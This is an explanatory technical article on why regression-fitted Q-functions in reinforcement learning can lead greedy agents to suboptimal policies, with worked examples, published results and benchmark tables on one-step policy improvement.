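# Why fitting a Q-function by regression can miss the optimal policy in reinforcement learning

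## Fitting a Q-function and acting on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Many methods use a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. With a good Q-function, the agent can simply pick the action with the highest prediction. Because a Q-function outputs numbers, ordinary regression can fit one to recorded experience, much as it can predict house prices from floor area.

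However, regression minimizes average prediction error, while the agent needs a function whose highest-scoring actions earn the most reward. This difference is often harmless, but in some problems small enough to solve by hand, repeatedly fitting the function and acting on it leads to worse behaviour than the same model could represent, and more data does not help.

### A problem with two decisions

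The problem is usually formalized as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probability p(s′, r | s, a) is the chance of receiving reward r and moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future.

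Here is a deterministic MDP with two states, A and B, and two actions, left and right. Every episode starts in A. Going left in A gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Going right in A gives no reward and leads to B, where left gives a reward of 1, right gives a reward of 5, and either one ends the episode.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can shrink later rewards, making the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 5 in state B would be worth 4.5 from state A. The example uses γ = 1.

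The state-value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-function of a policy, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. The first action is free, and everything after it belongs to π. The optimal Q-function, Q*, has the same free first action with the best possible behaviour after it. For the example:

| State and action | Q of "always left" | Q* |
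|---|---|---|
| A, left | 2 | 2 |
| A, right | 1 | 5 |
| B, left | 1 | 1 |
| B, right | 5 | 5 |

Only one row differs. Going right in A is worth 1 if the agent then goes left, and 5 if it then goes right. The optimal policy is to go right both times.

### The recipe

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, separates prediction, which means estimating the return of a fixed policy, from control, which means finding the best policy. The recipe at issue here tries to get control out of repeated prediction:

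1. Collect experience, and attach to each state–action pair in it a target y, a number that the Q-function ought to output there.
2. From the function class F, the set of functions the chosen model can represent, take the f that minimises the weighted squared error Σ μ(s, a) [f(s, a) − y(s, a)]². The weight μ(s, a) is the share of the data that falls on that pair.
3. Switch to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest f(s, a) in every state.
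4. Go back to step 1.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) describes a closely related loop. It fits state values instead of action values, then computes the action values by looking one step ahead with a known model of the environment.

Real returns are noisy, but with unlimited data the noise drops out. If G is a random return with mean Qπ(s, a), then the expected squared error of a prediction f splits into two parts:

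E[(f − G)²] = (f − Qπ)² + Var(G)

The variance does not depend on f, so fitting to noisy returns picks the same function as fitting to the true Qπ. The result then depends on the class F and the weights μ. If Qπ is realizable, meaning F contains it, the best fit has zero error and equals Qπ wherever μ is positive, so the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the weights affect which function fits best. Sutton and Barto point out that a model with far fewer parameters than states cannot get every state right, and that making one estimate more accurate generally makes others less so, so one has to choose which states matter most. The common choice is the on-policy distribution, which weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. Sutton and Barto also concede that squared error may be the wrong objective, since they want values in order to find a better policy, and the best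 function for that purpose need not have the smallest error. The two functions can differ even in a problem with one state.

The recipe leaves the target y open, and the choice changes what the regression is estimating. Take the pair "right in A".

Suppose the data are old records from an agent that flipped a fair coin to choose its action in every state. Of the recorded episodes that go right in A, half later earn 1 and half later earn 5, so the average return is 3. Because these returns come from a fixed data-collecting policy, refitting to the same records gives 3 every time, however the greedy policy has changed.

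Alternatively, the agent can gather fresh episodes in every round and use the returns of the current policy. The target is then 1 while the policy goes left in B, and 5 once it goes right there. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, study this case with a separate table entry for each state-action pair. If the policy stayed fixed, the estimates would converge to its Q-function, provided every pair kept receiving updates. But the estimates determine the policy and the policy determines the returns, so the long-run behaviour depends on how those returns change. Targets made of observed returns are called Monte Carlo targets, whether the episodes are fixed or fresh.

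The remaining option needs no complete episodes. A bootstrapped target combines the observed reward with the model's own estimate of what follows:

y = r + γ max f(s′, a′), with the maximum over the actions a′ available in s′

If all estimates start at 0, the target for "right in A" is 0 in the first round. That round also fits the 5 for "right in B", so the target for "right in A" is 5 in the second round. The targets depend partly on the regression's own earlier estimates, so they can change even when the data do not. A function class that includes the true Q-function does not necessarily determine where the process ends up. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) gives an example with such a class in which the bootstrapped equation has two solutions.

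### Why the exact version works

We have good reason to expect the recipe to succeed because policy iteration, the exact method it descends from, always does. Policy iteration alternates between computing the current policy's values exactly and switching to the policy that is greedy for those values. *From Convex Optimization to MDPs* (2021) traces the method to Howard in 1960 and Bellman in 1966.

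In the example, the agent starts with "always left", whose exact values are in the first column of the table. Going left is worth more in A (2 versus 1), and going right is worth more in B (5 versus 1). The new policy therefore goes left in A and right in B. It still earns only 2 from the start, because it never reaches B, but its value in B has risen from 1 to 5. In the next evaluation, going right in A is also worth 5, because it leads to B. The agent then switches to "always right", and a further round changes nothing.

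The policy improvement theorem is what makes this work in general. Let π and π′ be deterministic policies such that Qπ(s, π′(s)) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state: using π′ for a single step and then returning to π is never worse than staying with π. Then Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state, and wherever the first inequality is strict, so is the second. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, has a proof that simply applies the assumption again at each later step:

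Vπ(s) ≤ Qπ(s, π′(s))
= E[r₁ + γVπ(s₁)]
≤ E[r₁ + γQπ(s₁, π′(s₁))]
= E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²Vπ(s₂)]
≤ … ≤ Vπ′(s)

The expectations are over what happens when the agent follows π′. Each pass replaces one more step of π with a step of π′, until every step follows π′.

A policy π′ that is greedy for Qπ meets the condition, since the best action under Qπ is at least as good as whatever π does. Switching to π′ therefore never lowers the value of any state. If it doesn't raise the value of any state either, then Vπ′ = Vπ, and Vπ′(s) equals the maximum over actions of E[r + γVπ′(s′)] in every state. This is the Bellman optimality equation, which only the optimal values satisfy. Oliviers and Vinnicombe state the consequence that a deterministic policy that is greedy for its own action values must be optimal. One can therefore check whether a policy is optimal from its own Q-function, without comparing it with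 any other policy.

Each round of policy iteration improves the policy until it is optimal, so no suboptimal policy can recur. For a finite MDP, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) therefore bounds the number of rounds by the number of deterministic policies, which is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. This bound is 4 in the example and enormous in most other problems. The survey listed the worst case as an open question, and *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the number of rounds can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, even without randomness. Policy iteration typically takes far fewer rounds. Sutton and Barto's car-rental problem, in which a manager moves cars overnight between two sites holding up to 20 each, has 441 states, and policy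 iteration solves it in four improvements.

### What the guarantee assumes

Each inequality in the argument uses the exact values of Qπ. A fitted f that is too high for one action and too low for another can make a harmful switch look like a gain. Sutton and Barto say that the policy improvement theorem no longer holds under function approximation, because raising the value of one state no longer guarantees a better policy overall. The damage is bounded when the error is small in every state, but a small average error is a much weaker condition.

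It also needs a value for every action in every state, including actions that the current policy never takes. In the example, an agent that always goes left only ever produces the episode "left in A, reward 2", so it learns nothing about B. Theorists often deal with this by assuming exploring starts, which means that every state–action pair has some positive probability of opening an episode. This assumption is too weak, because the probability could shrink too quickly from one episode to the next. Oliviers and Vinnicombe consider a pair that opens episode k with probability 1/(k + 2)², counting from k = 0. The probability is always positive, but there is still a 50% chance that the pair never opens an episode. They therefore require a fixed minimum probability.

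Finally, the proof assumes that the environment does not react to the policy, since it replaces π with π′ while holding the transition probabilities and rewards fixed. Suppose an agent makes a single decision against a rival who studies its policy beforehand. If the policy is to go left, left yields 10 and right would yield 11. If the policy is to go right, left would yield 0 and right yields 1. Going right looks better by 1 under either policy, so greedy improvement switches from left to right and stays there, and the agent's reward falls from 10 to 1. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that agents that learn action values can converge only to ratifiable policies, which choose only actions that are optimal given the policy itself. Going left is the best policy in this example, but it is not ratifiable. The same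 concern arises outside decision theory, wherever deploying a policy changes the conditions it will meet. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier work on such settings retrained repeatedly to reach a policy that is stable in the environment it creates, but that policy can be suboptimal.

### What counts as failure

The recipe can only output a policy that is greedy for some function in the class F. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π from the start of an episode, and J_F is the highest J among these greedy policies. A fixed point is an estimate and policy that stay the same after another round of fitting and greedy choice. The recipe fails on a problem if, with unlimited data, it settles at a fixed point whose policy has J(π) < J_F, or cycles forever through policies, at least one of which has J(π) < J_F.

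We compare the fitted policy with the best policy the function class F can express. If no function in F has the optimal policy as its greedy policy, we attribute missing the optimum to the function class rather than the fitting procedure. We count cycling between policies as failure even when the cycle includes the best policy, because stopping training at an arbitrary moment may leave the agent with a bad one. Anderson (2000) constructed an MDP in which Q-learning, a bootstrapped method, with a small neural network alternates between the optimal policy and a worse one, while an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly converges to the optimal policy.

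An agent can settle on a bad policy in an even simpler setup. In the earlier example with states A and B, suppose the model ignores the state, so it has one number for left and one for right. Its greedy policies are "always left", which earns 2, and "always right", which earns 5 and is optimal, so J_F = 5. Suppose also that 90% of training episodes start in A and 10% in B, that a coin flip picks the first action and the current policy picks the rest, and that we fit only the return of the first action. Under "always left", the best-fitting number for left is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and for right it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Left has the higher value, so the policy doesn't change and the next round gives the same two numbers. An agent that starts with "always right" fits 1.9 for left and 5 for right, so it also keeps its policy. The result therefore depends on the starting policy. If half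 the episodes had started in each state, the fit under "always left" would have been 1.5 for left and 3 for right, and the agent would have switched to "always right".

Too little data, poor exploration and numerical divergence do not explain this result. Too little data can put noisy averages in the wrong order, but the numbers above are exact expectations, and a larger sample would only reproduce them more precisely. Poor exploration leaves actions untried, but here every action in every state occurs at a fixed rate, and a table with four separate entries would find the optimal policy from the same starting distribution. In numerical divergence, the estimates grow without limit. Sutton and Barto give a two-state bootstrapping example in which a parameter starts at 10, rises to about 11, then about 12.1, and keeps growing. Anyone watching the training run would notice that. Rawat warns that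 reinforcement learning can also converge to suboptimal policies with no diagnostic sign. This describes the stuck agent, whose estimates stay at 1.9 and 1.4 because no other pair would give a smaller error on its data.

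## Accurate values and correctly ordered actions

The stuck agent's model in the earlier example could not distinguish its two states, and the returns it fitted depended on the agent's later choices. Regression can also lead to the wrong action in a simpler problem, with one state, one decision and no future rewards to predict.

### One state and two actions

In a made-up example, an agent chooses once between left, which is worth 1, and right, which is worth 2. The model has a single weight w and estimates each action's value as Q = w × feature, where the feature is 2 for left and 1 for right. Left gets the higher estimate when w is positive, and right does when w is negative. Every function in the class with w < 0 therefore chooses correctly.

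Suppose half of the data come from each action. The regression then minimises

½(2w − 1)² + ½(w − 2)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 4, so w = 0.8. The estimates are then 1.6 for left and 0.8 for right, and the agent goes left. With w = −1, the estimates would be −2 and −1, and the agent would correctly go right. But the mean squared error is 9 for w = −1, ten times the 0.9 for w = 0.8. Negative weights closer to 0 fit better than −1, but their error stays above 2.5, its value at w = 0.

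A different mix of data does not help. If a share p of the data comes from left and the rest from right, the best-fitting weight is

w = 2 / (1 + 3p)

The fitted weight ranges from 2, when all the data come from right, to 0.5, when all of them come from left. It is never negative because both true values and both features are positive. A negative weight would make both predictions negative, and moving it towards zero would bring both closer to the truth.

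Now suppose the agent collects its own data, always taking the action it currently rates highest, and starts with right, the better action. It observes only rewards of 2, which w = 2 fits perfectly. The same weight gives left, which the agent has not tried, an estimate of 4, so the agent switches to left and observes only rewards of 1. The new fit, w = 0.5, also has zero error and gives estimates of 1 for left and 0.5 for right. The agent therefore keeps choosing left, a fixed point that earns 1 even though the class can express a policy that earns 2.

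The agent started with the optimal policy and lost it by fitting its data perfectly. Occasional exploration would not help. If the agent tried right 10% of the time, the weight would be about 0.54, which still favours left. Every possible data mix gives the same wrong choice here, whereas the earlier stuck agent would have escaped if more episodes had started in state B.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

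Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in the two estimates. With equal data, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

½(e₁² + e₂²) = [(e₁ + e₂)/2]² + [(e₁ − e₂)/2]²

The sum term measures the error in the overall level of the two estimates. Adding 10 to both estimates would change this term a lot without affecting the agent's choice. The difference term measures the error in how much better one action is than the other, and only this error can make the agent choose the wrong action.

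For w = 0.8 the errors are +0.6 and −1.2, which gives 0.09 for the level and 0.81 for the difference. For w = −1 both errors are −3, which gives 9 for the level and 0 for the difference. So w = −1 gives the exact advantage of going right, although both action values are off by 3. The regression minimizes the sum of the two parts, so it selects w = 0.8, which makes the level nearly right but the difference wrong.

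Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, make the same point with two states worth 10 and 5. Estimates of 15 and 0 rank the states correctly even though each is off by 5, while estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3 but rank them in the wrong order.

The action gap is the difference in true value between the best and second-best action in a state. If every estimate is within half the action gap of the true value, the best action is guaranteed to have the highest estimate. The gap in the one-state example is 1, so this guarantee requires both estimates to be within 0.5 of the true values. But no weight brings the larger of the two errors below 1. The weight that reaches this minimum, w = 1, is off by 1 on each action and also picks left, so minimizing the largest error instead of the average error would not have fixed the example.

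Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, prove a more general bound for one-step decisions. Their problem is choosing a treatment for each patient from clinical trial data, which amounts to fitting a Q-function by regression and acting greedily on it once. Suppose that the trial gives every treatment to every type of patient with probability at least 1/S. Then the expected reward lost by acting on the fitted function is at most

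2 √S × √(excess error)

where the excess error is the mean squared error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. For the one-state example with equal data, S = 2. At w = 0.8 the bound is about 2.7 and the actual loss is 1. At w = −1 the bound is about 8.5 and the actual loss is zero. A small value error therefore guarantees a small loss, but a large value error tells us very little.

Qian and Murphy also show that the bound still holds when it uses only the error in the treatment effect, which is the Q-function minus its average over the treatments for that patient. This removes the level part of the error, so at w = −1 the bound falls from 8.5 to 0, the correct value. They point out that no bound holds in the reverse direction, since many different treatment-effect functions lead to the same choices.

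With more than two actions, even the order matters only in part, because a greedy agent needs just the best action to be on top. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, study one-state problems with four actions and two features per action. In one of them the true values are 9, 8, 7 and 6:

| Action | Features | True value | Least-squares estimate | Estimate with weights (−3, −1) |
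|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 0 | 9 | −0.6 | 3 |
| 2 | 0, −2 | 8 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 7 | −1.8 | −1 |
| 4 | 2, 0 | 6 | 1.2 | −6 |

Least squares ranks action 2 highest and the best action below the worst one. The weights (−3, −1) put all four actions in the correct order. Their total squared error is 280, compared with 212 for least squares, so ordering the actions correctly adds much less error here than in the two-action example.

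Mei and colleagues compare this with a second problem that has the same true values and feature vectors, but with the vectors assigned to the actions in a different order. The smallest achievable error, measured as the square root of the total squared error, is almost the same (14.2 instead of 14.6), but this time the least-squares fit ranks the best action first. The size of the error therefore can't be used to predict which problem regression will solve. Mei and colleagues also study natural policy gradient, a method that repeatedly adds the least-squares fit to each action's score. They prove that in one-state problems, it reaches the best action from every starting point if and only if that fit ranks the best action strictly first.

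### A problem with consequences

Weaver and Baxter show the same failure in an MDP where actions have lasting effects. The MDP has two states, A and B, with the same two actions in each. "Head for A" leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B otherwise, and "head for B" does the reverse. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it stays in B and no reward otherwise. The discount factor is 0.5. The optimal policy is to always head for B.

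Under this optimal policy, A is worth 0.64 and B is worth 1.44. The model estimates state values as w × feature, with a feature of 2 for A and 1 for B, so B gets the higher estimate only if w is negative. Weaver and Baxter fit w with temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ), a family of methods in which λ sets how much the targets rely on observed returns. At λ = 1 the method fits the full returns, so these are Monte Carlo targets. The optimal policy spends 20% of its time in A and 80% in B, and the best fit with those weights is

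w = (0.2 × 2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 1 × 1.44) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.88

The estimates are 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B. Weaver and Baxter started the learner at w = −10, where it ranked the states correctly, but w moved to 0.88 during training on the optimal policy's behavior.

The agent turns these estimates into a policy by looking one step ahead and comparing only the estimated values of the two possible next states, so it heads for A everywhere. A proper look-ahead also counts the immediate reward, which in B favours heading for B. Redoing the calculation with this reward included would show how much of the failure is left.

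With the reward included, the advantage of heading for B over heading for A is

- in state A: 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.88 − 1.76) = −0.264
- in state B: 0.6 × 1 − 0.264 = +0.336

The 0.6 is how much heading for B raises the agent's probability of landing there. The agent now acts correctly in B, where the reward outweighs the error in the estimates, but it still chooses the wrong action in A, where neither action earns an immediate reward.

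Repeating the whole procedure doesn't correct the policy. The new policy heads for A from A and for B from B, so the agent tends to stay where it is and spends half its time in each state. Under this policy, A is worth about 0.23 and B about 1.37. The refitted weight is about 0.37, which is smaller than before but still positive, so the agent makes the same choices again and the policy is a fixed point. It earns an average of 0.4 per step, while the optimal policy earns 0.64. With Weaver and Baxter's simpler look-ahead, the loop ends at a worse policy, which always heads for A and earns 0.04 per step.

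Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, give a version that avoids the complication about immediate rewards. They attach the reward to the state itself: each step spent in state 2 earns 1, and each step in state 1 earns nothing, whatever the agent does there. Comparing the next states is then the full comparison. One action leads to state 2 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. The features are again 2 and 1, so the model needs a negative weight to prefer state 2. For a discount factor α, the fit under the optimal policy is

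w = (3 + α) / (9(1 − α))

The fitted weight is positive for every α from 0 up to 1, so the greedy policy is wrong in both states however far ahead the agent looks. Fitting again under the wrong policy also gives a positive weight, so the agent keeps earning an average reward of 1/3 per step instead of 2/3.

At α = 0.6 the two states are worth exactly 1 and 2, as in the one-action-per-episode example above, and the fitted weight is 1. Baxter and Bartlett illustrate this case by plotting the value of state 1 on the horizontal axis and the value of state 2 on the vertical axis. The true values are the point (1, 2), and the functions that the model can represent form a straight line through the origin. If each axis is stretched by the square root of how often the policy visits that state, squared distance in the plot equals the weighted squared error. The regression solution is therefore the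 point where a perpendicular from the true point meets the line, which corresponds to the values (2, 1).

The diagonal where both states have equal value separates the functions that lead to the right policy from those that lead to the wrong one. The true point is on one side and the fitted point is on the other. The position of the diagonal does not affect where the perpendicular lands.

Weaver and Baxter also have a three-state problem, with two weights instead of one. States A and B are each worth 12.16 and state C is worth 12.96, so the agent should always try to reach C. After two million updates, starting from weights that implemented the optimal policy, the estimates are roughly 25 for A, 15 for B and 11 for C, which ranks the best state last. The true values differ little relative to their size, so most of the squared error depends on how close the estimates are to the general level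 of those values.

### Backgammon

Weaver and Baxter studied whether this happens outside toy problems by using backgammon, the game in which temporal-difference learning had its most famous success. Their program was a network with no hidden layer and 209 inputs: 200 for the board, 8 for hand-coded features and one constant. They trained many of these networks by self-play and tested them against a fixed program called PUBEVAL, with at least 2,000 games per test. In about half of the runs, the networks got better, then noticeably worse, and then recovered to win about 80% of games.

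The dip alone doesn't prove much, because in self-play the policy keeps changing and the values being learned change with it. So they froze a network from the start of one of these dips, after 6,500 games, and trained a copy of it on the games the frozen network played. To measure the copy's value error, they took 2,000 positions from games between the frozen network and PUBEVAL, and played each one out 200 times to estimate its true value.

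The copy's win rate against PUBEVAL fell from 0.46 to 0.30. At first its value error rose, which would explain worse play. But the error then fell by half while the win rate kept dropping.

I think this result suggests an ordering error but doesn't cleanly demonstrate one. Weaver and Baxter report the numbers for one run. They used λ = 0, so the targets came from the network's own estimates, which can cause separate problems. They also measured the error on positions the frozen player reached, but the copy's win rate depends on the positions it reaches itself, where its predictions might not have improved. The effect was weaker with smaller learning rates or larger λ. The self-play runs also recovered, so the dip was temporary rather than a fixed point.

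### Are the features to blame?

The small examples may seem contrived because they use a feature that is larger for the worse action, in a model with no constant term. Linear regression normally includes an intercept, a constant b chosen by the fit. In the one-state example, Q = b + w × feature fits both actions exactly with b = 3 and w = −1, so the fitted values rank the actions correctly.

Subtracting 3 from every reward gives the same result without changing the model. The two actions are then worth −2 and −1, and the original one-weight model fits them perfectly with w = −1. Right is still better by 1, so the agent should still choose it. The original failure came from the overall level of the rewards, not from the difference between the actions.

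The complaint holds for most of the examples above. With an intercept, the two-state models have two free parameters to fit two values and the three-state model has three to fit three, so those fits become exact and the agent chooses correctly. In the four-action problem of Mei and colleagues, three free parameters still cannot match all four values, but the estimates become 8.6, 8.2, 7.4 and 5.8, which is the right order. Baxter and Bartlett (2000) themselves call the three-state features a "rather odd choice" in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*.

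Weaver and Baxter's experiment with the acrobot, a simulated gymnast swinging from a bar, has the same weakness. Its model has no intercept and only one feature, which is never negative. The rewards are never negative either, so the fitted weight was bound to be positive. A positive weight happened to give the worse of the two policies the model could express, with an estimated return of 0.4 instead of 24.4.

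However, an intercept adds the same constant everywhere, and in most problems some states are better than others whatever the agent does. Here is another made-up example, with an intercept this time. An episode starts in a poor state or a rich state with equal probability, and the agent makes one choice:

| State and action | Feature | True value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, left | 2 | 1 | 2.2 |
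| Poor, right | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Rich, left | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Rich, right | 4 | 5 | 3.8 |

With equal data on all four rows, the best fit is 0.6 + 0.8 × feature. This fit ranks left above right in both states, although right is better in both. Any negative weight on the feature would rank the actions correctly.

The feature predicts value well across states because it is much higher in the rich state, but within a state it is higher for the worse action. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A chess program's count of its own pieces could behave the same way. Having more pieces generally goes with winning, but in some positions the best move is a sacrifice.

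The loop also fails here. If the agent always goes right and fits only its own data, it gets 1 + 1 × feature. This predicts 3 for left in the poor state and 6 in the rich state, so the agent switches to left in both. The next fit is −1 + 1 × feature, and the agent stays with left. It has gone from the best policy to the worst, even though each fit had zero error on the actions the agent was taking at the time.

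Young and Sutton find the same outcome in problems with several steps. They use state aggregation, which sorts states into groups and learns one value for each group. Such a model can already represent any constant, so adding an intercept would not change what it can fit. In their examples, the recipe can converge to the worst possible policy even though the model can fit every deterministic policy's values exactly on the states that policy visits.

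A separate constant for each state would solve the poor-and-rich example, but it would require one parameter per state. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse the general case, where the reward is a part that the model can learn plus an arbitrary amount that depends only on the state. They prove that in some cases regression on the values loses reward while regression on the differences between actions finds the best policy. They also tested both methods on choosing between language-model responses, using 3,072 features taken from inside a language model rather than features picked to make regression fail. With 512 scored responses per prompt, training on differences rather than on values reduced the shortfall from the best response by 10% to 24%, depending on which model supplied the scores.

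Qian and Murphy have an example that needs neither a strange feature nor a difference in level between states. Each patient has a characteristic X, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and receives one of two treatments, coded A = 1 and A = −1, by the flip of a fair coin. The average response is

(X − 1/3)² × A

The square is never negative, so treatment 1 is at least as good for everyone. The model, which most analysts would try first, has an intercept and terms for X, A and their interaction, XA. It can express "always give treatment 1" with a positive weight on A and zero weight on XA.

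With unlimited data, least squares gives

(4/9 − 2X/3) × A

The true benefit of treatment 1 follows a curve that falls to zero at X = 1/3 and then rises. The model can only fit a straight line to this curve. The line follows the long decline on the left, crosses zero at X = 2/3 and keeps falling, so the fitted rule gives the wrong treatment to everyone with X above 2/3, which is one patient in six. At X = 1, treatment 1 is better by 8/9, but the model estimates that it is worse by 4/9. The average response under the fitted rule is 29/81, or about 0.36, compared with 4/9, or about 0.44, if everyone received treatment 1.

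Adding the term X²A would let the model fit this curve exactly. Qian and Murphy recommend starting from a rich model with many terms and using a penalty to limit their number. This is sensible because a richer model is more likely to have errors that are small compared with the action gaps. But the analyst has to know that a term is missing, and in this example the simpler model already contained the best rule.

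## Whose future behaviour the Q-function assumes

A table with a separate entry for every state–action pair can fit any Q-function exactly, so it avoids the ordering errors described in the previous section. Its greedy policy can still be suboptimal, because observed returns depend on what the agent did later in the episode. If the agent is about to change its behaviour, the values it learns from those returns may reflect later actions that it will no longer take.

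### An exact fit that picks the wrong action

In state 1, going left pays 1 and ends the episode. Going right pays nothing and leads to state 2, where the good action pays 2, the bad action pays 0, and either one ends the episode. The best possible return is 2. Suppose the policy that collects the data, β, flips a fair coin in state 1 and takes the good action in state 2 only 10% of the time. With unlimited data, regression on the observed returns gives the values in the middle column:

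| State and action | Q of β | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 1 | 1 |
| 1, right | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2, good | 2 | 2 |
| 2, bad | 0 | 0 |

The values in the middle column are all correct. Going right is worth 0.2 to an agent that usually makes a mistake in state 2. The greedy policy for these values would take the good action in state 2, but it goes left in state 1 because the value of going right assumes the usual mistake, and so it earns 1.

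Q* doesn't depend on how often β takes the good action. But if β took it with probability p, going right would be worth 2p, and the greedy policy would go right only for p above 1/2.

As in policy iteration, a second round can correct the mistake, because going right returns 2 under the new policy. If the agent still occasionally goes right and then follows the new policy, each of those episodes returns 2, and the estimate for going right rises above 1. But if the agent always follows the new policy, it never reaches state 2 again, so the estimate stays at 0.2 and the agent keeps getting a return of 1.

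The old records contain state 2, but averaging their full returns again still gives 0.2. The agent has to either use a bootstrapped target, which is 0 + 2 = 2 here, or average only the episodes in which β happened to take the good action. The second method keeps one in ten of the episodes that went right. With ten such decisions in a row, it would keep one in ten billion.

Longer problems can need more rounds. If we add a state 0 in which stopping pays 1.5 and continuing leads to state 1, the first greedy policy stops there because continuing is worth only 0.6 under β. The second round evaluates this greedy policy, which goes left in state 1, so continuing is worth 1 and the agent still stops in state 0. That round also switches the action in state 1 to right, so continuing becomes worth 2 in the third round.

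### One step of policy improvement

Some methods deliberately do only one round, which is called one-step policy improvement. They fit the Q-function of the data policy, then switch to a policy that favours the actions with the highest fitted values. If the fitted values are exact, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the greedy policy is at least as good as the data policy in every state. In the example, β earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and the greedy policy earns 1.

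The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state: Aβ(s, a) = Qβ(s, a) − Vβ(s). The performance difference lemma, which Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, credit to Kakade and Langford, connects advantages to returns. For any policy π,

J(π) − J(β) = the expected sum of Aβ(s, a) over an episode in which the agent follows π

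A greedy policy only takes actions whose advantage is zero or more, so the sum cannot be negative. This guarantees only that the policy does no worse than β. In the example, left has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and right has 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The good action in state 2 has an advantage of 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The advantages along the optimal path therefore add up to −0.4 + 1.8 = 1.4, which is how much higher its return is than β's. The greedy policy never reaches state 2 because it would first have to go right, which has a negative advantage.

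So the guarantee is only that the new policy is no worse than the data policy. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), which proposes a one-step method, notes that a single step cannot guarantee optimal behaviour in general. Even the weaker guarantee fails if the Q-function is fitted badly, as the earlier example with poor and rich states showed.

In *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) built a gridworld with a reward of +1 in one cell and −10 in another. In three cells, the optimal policy moves towards the +1 cell, while the one-step policy moves away from it. This is probably because, as in the two-step example, the data policy moves at random and can enter the −10 cell when it is near the +1 cell.

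### Why practitioners still use it

On many standard test problems, acting greedily on the Q-function of even a very bad policy is optimal. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact values for 155 deterministic problems taken from Atari games, Procgen game levels and MiniGrid mazes. In 104 of them, this was true of the uniformly random policy. Random play later on lowers the value of every action, but in these 104 problems the best action still has the highest value.

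PPO, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, also succeeded more often on problems with this property. It found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 problems that have the property and in 15 of the 51 that lack it. Laidlaw and colleagues limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, in some cases to keep the number of states manageable, so the full games may be harder.

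Randomness in the environment weakens the result somewhat. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) repeats the analysis with "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. One greedy step then comes close to optimal in more than half of the problems, getting at least 95% of the way from the lowest return to the highest. If the agent first looks ahead a few steps, it reaches this threshold in many more.

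The practical case for one step is strongest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed set of records and cannot collect more. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared three versions of the same method on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data for simulated robots. All three keep the new policy close to the data policy. One version takes a single improvement step, another takes several and re-estimates the Q-function fully each time, and the last alternates continually between tiny updates of the Q-function and the policy. Higher scores are better:

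| Robot and source of data | One step | Several steps | Continual updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-skill policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-skill policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium-skill policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the losses to the re-estimation. Evaluating a new policy from old records requires values for actions that the records rarely contain, and the estimates of these values have large errors. The errors act like extra rewards for certain states and actions, and each improvement step moves the policy towards those where the false rewards are high. The next estimate contains much the same errors because it reuses the same records.

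These problems come from limited data. In the two-step example, which had unlimited data on both states, the second round was better. The bottom row of the table is consistent with this. Further rounds help more with random data because the data cover more actions and a random policy's values are a poor guide to which actions are best. One-step improvement can't reach as good a policy as further rounds can in principle, but it uses estimates that the data can support.

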